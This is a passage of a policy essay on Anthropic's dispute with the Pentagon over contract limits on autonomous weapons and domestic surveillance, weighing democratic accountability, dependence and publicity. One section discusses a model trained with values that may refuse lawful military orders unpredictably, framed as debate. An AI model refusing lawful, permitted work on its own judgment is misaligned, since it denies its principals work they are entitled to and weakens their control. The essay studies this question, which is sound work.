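The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) is more worried about dependence. Its fellow Joel Thayer filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and "decline its business", but he objects when a company becomes embedded in military systems and keeps "a private veto over lawful operations". In the brief, he argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology puts operations at risk even if it intends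 no sabotage. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, complained that Anthropic sells itself as indispensable and then claims a right to decide when the country may use its technology. Anthropic had advertised its importance. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that the military and other agencies used Claude extensively for "mission-critical applications".

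Golden Dome, a planned missile shield that would put some weapons in space, shows why officials want no conditions. Michael said a weapon in orbit might have 90 seconds to hit a missile, too little time to rely on human control, according to Pirate Wires' *Inside Pentagon Anthropic deal culture clash*. AI might have to tell a warhead from a decoy and choose the weapon. He said Anthropic was open to that use. But a contract can't list every future emergency, and Michael said he needed "a reliable, steady partner" as weapons became more autonomous, The Republic reported.

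The argument from accountability is weaker when voters don't know what officials are doing, because elections are then a poor check on them. Much military and intelligence work is secret. The NSA, for example, collected Americans' call records for years before the public could object.

### Why a seller may set terms

A company can be entitled to set limits on a government even if it is unwise to try. The podcaster Robert Wiblin distinguishes the charge that Anthropic acted undemocratically from the charge that it was naive to set conditions because a state will crush any company that does.

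A court brief quoted by the Society for the Rule of Law argues that Anthropic may configure its products "as it sees fit" for lawful uses, just as the Pentagon may refuse to buy them. Judge Lin agreed in *Anthropic v. DOW Summary Judgment Order* (2026) that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free" to choose its AI supplier.

The rule that suppliers must accept every lawful use came from Hegseth's memorandum, not from a statute, which also weakens Michael's appeal to Congress. For more than thirty years Congress has told agencies to buy commercial products where practicable, and sellers traditionally supply these on commercial terms, according to TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). The trade associations behind the brief have an interest here, since their members sell to the government on such terms. The preference for commercial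 products also doesn't oblige an agency to accept any particular condition. Still, it is hard to call a seller's conditions undemocratic when Congress has encouraged agencies to buy this way.

Anthropic's supporters can also argue that a developer knows its product's weaknesses best, because it sees its model fail in many settings that one customer never encounters. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reported that Amodei wrote in his public refusal that the most advanced AI systems were "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and could not match the judgment of trained troops. But the military knows more about its own operations, and a developer could warn it about a model's weaknesses instead of banning a use.

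Officials had already decided to accept some risk that a model would not reliably do what people intend. Hegseth's memorandum, quoted in the University of Oxford's *Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* (2026), said that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Someone accountable for winning wars is entitled to make that judgment. A developer is also entitled to decline to take part, much as an engineer may refuse to certify a bridge she thinks unsafe, even though the owner can hire someone else.

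Technical knowledge supports the limit on weapons much better than the limit on surveillance. An unreliable model might kill the wrong person, but a surveillance system can do more harm the better it works. Anthropic's surveillance limit depends on the claim that the law has fallen behind the technology. Amodei pointed out in a newspaper interview that it isn't illegal to record conversations in public places. AI could transcribe those recordings and connect them to map a political opposition of 100 million people. Lawmakers had little reason to forbid this when nobody could listen to so many conversations.

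Michael could answer that Congress has had years to ban the purchase of Americans' data and has chosen not to. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Congress has neglected a problem or decided to leave it alone, and a company has no special authority to say which.

But the surveillance limit has its own defence. Anthropic called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values" (Ford, 2026, *AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military use*). Officials can claim to answer to voters only if voters feel free to criticize and replace them. People who think the government is mapping their opinions and friendships may be less willing to do either. Accountability to voters is therefore a weaker reason for a company to defer to officials when they could use the disputed power against those voters.

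### When does a limit become a veto?

Hardly anyone in this debate objects when a company declines to sell to a government. By Thayer's standard, Google did nothing wrong when it let its Maven contract lapse. The Pentagon lost a supplier but could still decide how to use its drone footage.

A limit in a signed contract is harder to judge, though "veto" is a misleading word for a term the government has agreed to. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's terms in July 2025, when Hegseth was already in charge. In *Anthropic and the Department of War*, the blogger thezvi saw a big difference between the Pentagon refusing such terms in a new contract and demanding, with a threat, that a company remove them from an existing one. The distinction is sound, but this dispute involved both situations, because the two sides were also negotiating a new deployment on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon was free to ask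 for different terms there.

Some democratic objections remain even with an official's signature. In *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, Gantt (2026), a law student at Harvard, agrees with both limits but thinks elected representatives should set them. He calls it "reverse regulation" when private firms set rules for public institutions. He also thinks such rules are brittle, since a new chief executive or board could quietly revise them. Congress can repeal a statute too, but it has to vote in public. As evidence that company rules are brittle, Gantt cites Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who explained that the company had loosened its own safety policy partly because "unilateral commitments" made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

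AFPI's argument is most persuasive once the military depends on a product. If a supplier added a new restriction during a war, soldiers could die because of a decision they had no part in. The trade associations' brief describes contractors who have built so much of their software with Claude that they can't always tell which code it helped write. The associations cited this dependence to show how costly the ban on Claude was, but it would also give a supplier great power over its customers.

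Anthropic's two limits predated the military's heavy reliance on Claude, and the Pentagon was the side that wanted new terms, so Anthropic didn't use its position in this way. But an old limit can have the effect of a new one if nobody has settled what it means. The D.C. Circuit noted that a dispute arose during an overseas operation about whether Anthropic's prohibitions covered it.

Values trained into a model cause even more uncertainty. In a passage the court quoted, Kaplan says that Anthropic trains Claude to balance "helpfulness against harm avoidance" and to respect privacy and political freedom. A commander can't predict from these principles which lawful orders the model would refuse. The military version had fewer technical safeguards, but the problem remains for any developer that trains its models this way.

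A company can reduce the problem by writing narrow limits, agreeing on hard cases before deployment, letting the customer test the model and allowing time to replace it. Anthropic and the Pentagon had done some of this, but they had not agreed on how the weapons limit applied to missile defence.

### Critics of both sides

Some commentators thought the Pentagon was right to refuse Anthropic's terms but wrong to punish the company. A speaker in The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic* called it "perfectly reasonable" for the Pentagon to reject such restrictions on principle, but said "the punishment is the real question". Gizmodo's *Corporate Murder* quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, as writing that the government was treating Anthropic like a foreign adversary "simply for refusing to capitulate to their terms of business". He pointed out that officials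 had not designated the Chinese developer DeepSeek a supply chain risk.

Ball also joined a brief by the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank. In that brief, *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Hwang (2026) acknowledged that Congress had given the Pentagon substantial power over supply chain risks but supported Anthropic's request to suspend the designation.

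People can hold this view without deciding whether Anthropic's limits were right. If the company and the government can't agree, they stop working together, perhaps after a long handover if the military depends on the product.

Other critics thought Anthropic had asked for too little. One blog post, on Birchtree, was titled *Anthropic does the bare minimum, but these days that's impressive* (2026). Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Anthropic’s Statement To The ‘Department Of War’ Reads Like A Hostage Note* (2026), called the company's guidelines modest. He was dismayed that Amodei said he was proud to support "frontline warfighters" days after the government had tried to ruin his company.

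A serious moral argument supports this discomfort. Anthropic's limits left the military free to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, and the surveillance limit protects only Americans. Because foreigners can't vote in US elections, they also gain little from the accountability that Michael described. Someone who gives their interests equal weight might conclude, as Google's protesters did, that a company should stay out of military work. Amodei would answer that democracies need AI to defend themselves against autocratic rivals, and that refusing all military work would leave them weaker.

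### Is it better to settle the question in public?

If the Pentagon had quietly accepted Anthropic's limits, Americans would have gained some protection without knowing anyone had proposed to remove it. Gantt thinks this would have been bad for democracy. Voters would have learned less about the administration's plans for military AI, no legislator would have called a hearing, and people who might have demanded a law would have felt less need for one. He cites the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry that exposed domestic spying by the CIA and FBI in the 1970s. Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978 after the public reacted.

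That history shows that exposure can lead to reform, but not that private limits delay it, and Gantt gives no example of a contract that did. Publicity didn't bring quick legislation in 2026 either. Someone whose data the government might otherwise analyse this year could reasonably prefer a secret limit now to a possible law later.

But private bargaining can remove a protection without anyone noticing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* complains that "some men in a room" are setting the terms for American AI in war. That criticism applies as much to the Pentagon as to its suppliers. Officials who say the public should decide these questions through its representatives have a weak case for hiding the contract terms from the public.

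Publicity can endanger operations, but a company can usually discuss a rule without discussing a mission. When the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the military had used Claude to help plan the raid that captured Maduro, Anthropic declined to talk about the raid and said only that every use of Claude had to comply with its policies. Disclosing a rule can still help an enemy. If attackers know that a person must approve each shot, they may send more drones than the operators can handle. But Michael himself had raised the problem of drone swarms with reporters, so debating it in general terms was evidently not too dangerous.

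Hegseth called Anthropic's stand "corporate virtue-signaling", and a company can profit from looking principled. A selfish motive doesn't make an argument wrong, but it is a good reason to compare what the company says with what it signs. A company that appeals to the public should publish the disputed wording where secrecy rules allow. Otherwise it can claim credit for a limit that is much narrower than its public statements suggest, as OpenAI's spokesperson did when describing its position on autonomous weapons.

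Gantt is more troubled by sincere companies than by selfish ones, because a company that believes it is acting for everyone may decide in Congress's place, whereas an oil company lobbying for its own interests still asks Congress to decide. Anthropic can partly answer this concern by asking for legislation. In June, when the government restricted Anthropic's new models, the company called for a "transparent, fair, clear" process set by statute. It was talking about the release of models, but the same reasoning applies to the military's use of them.

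If a developer finds that its model misidentifies vehicles, it can tell the Pentagon privately, and publishing the flaw might help an enemy. Secrecy is harder to justify when the disagreement is about whether the government may analyse bulk data about its own citizens, because the people affected take no part in the negotiation. A developer could publish the clause it objects to, explain the details to the congressional committees that oversee the military and intelligence agencies, and keep particular operations secret.
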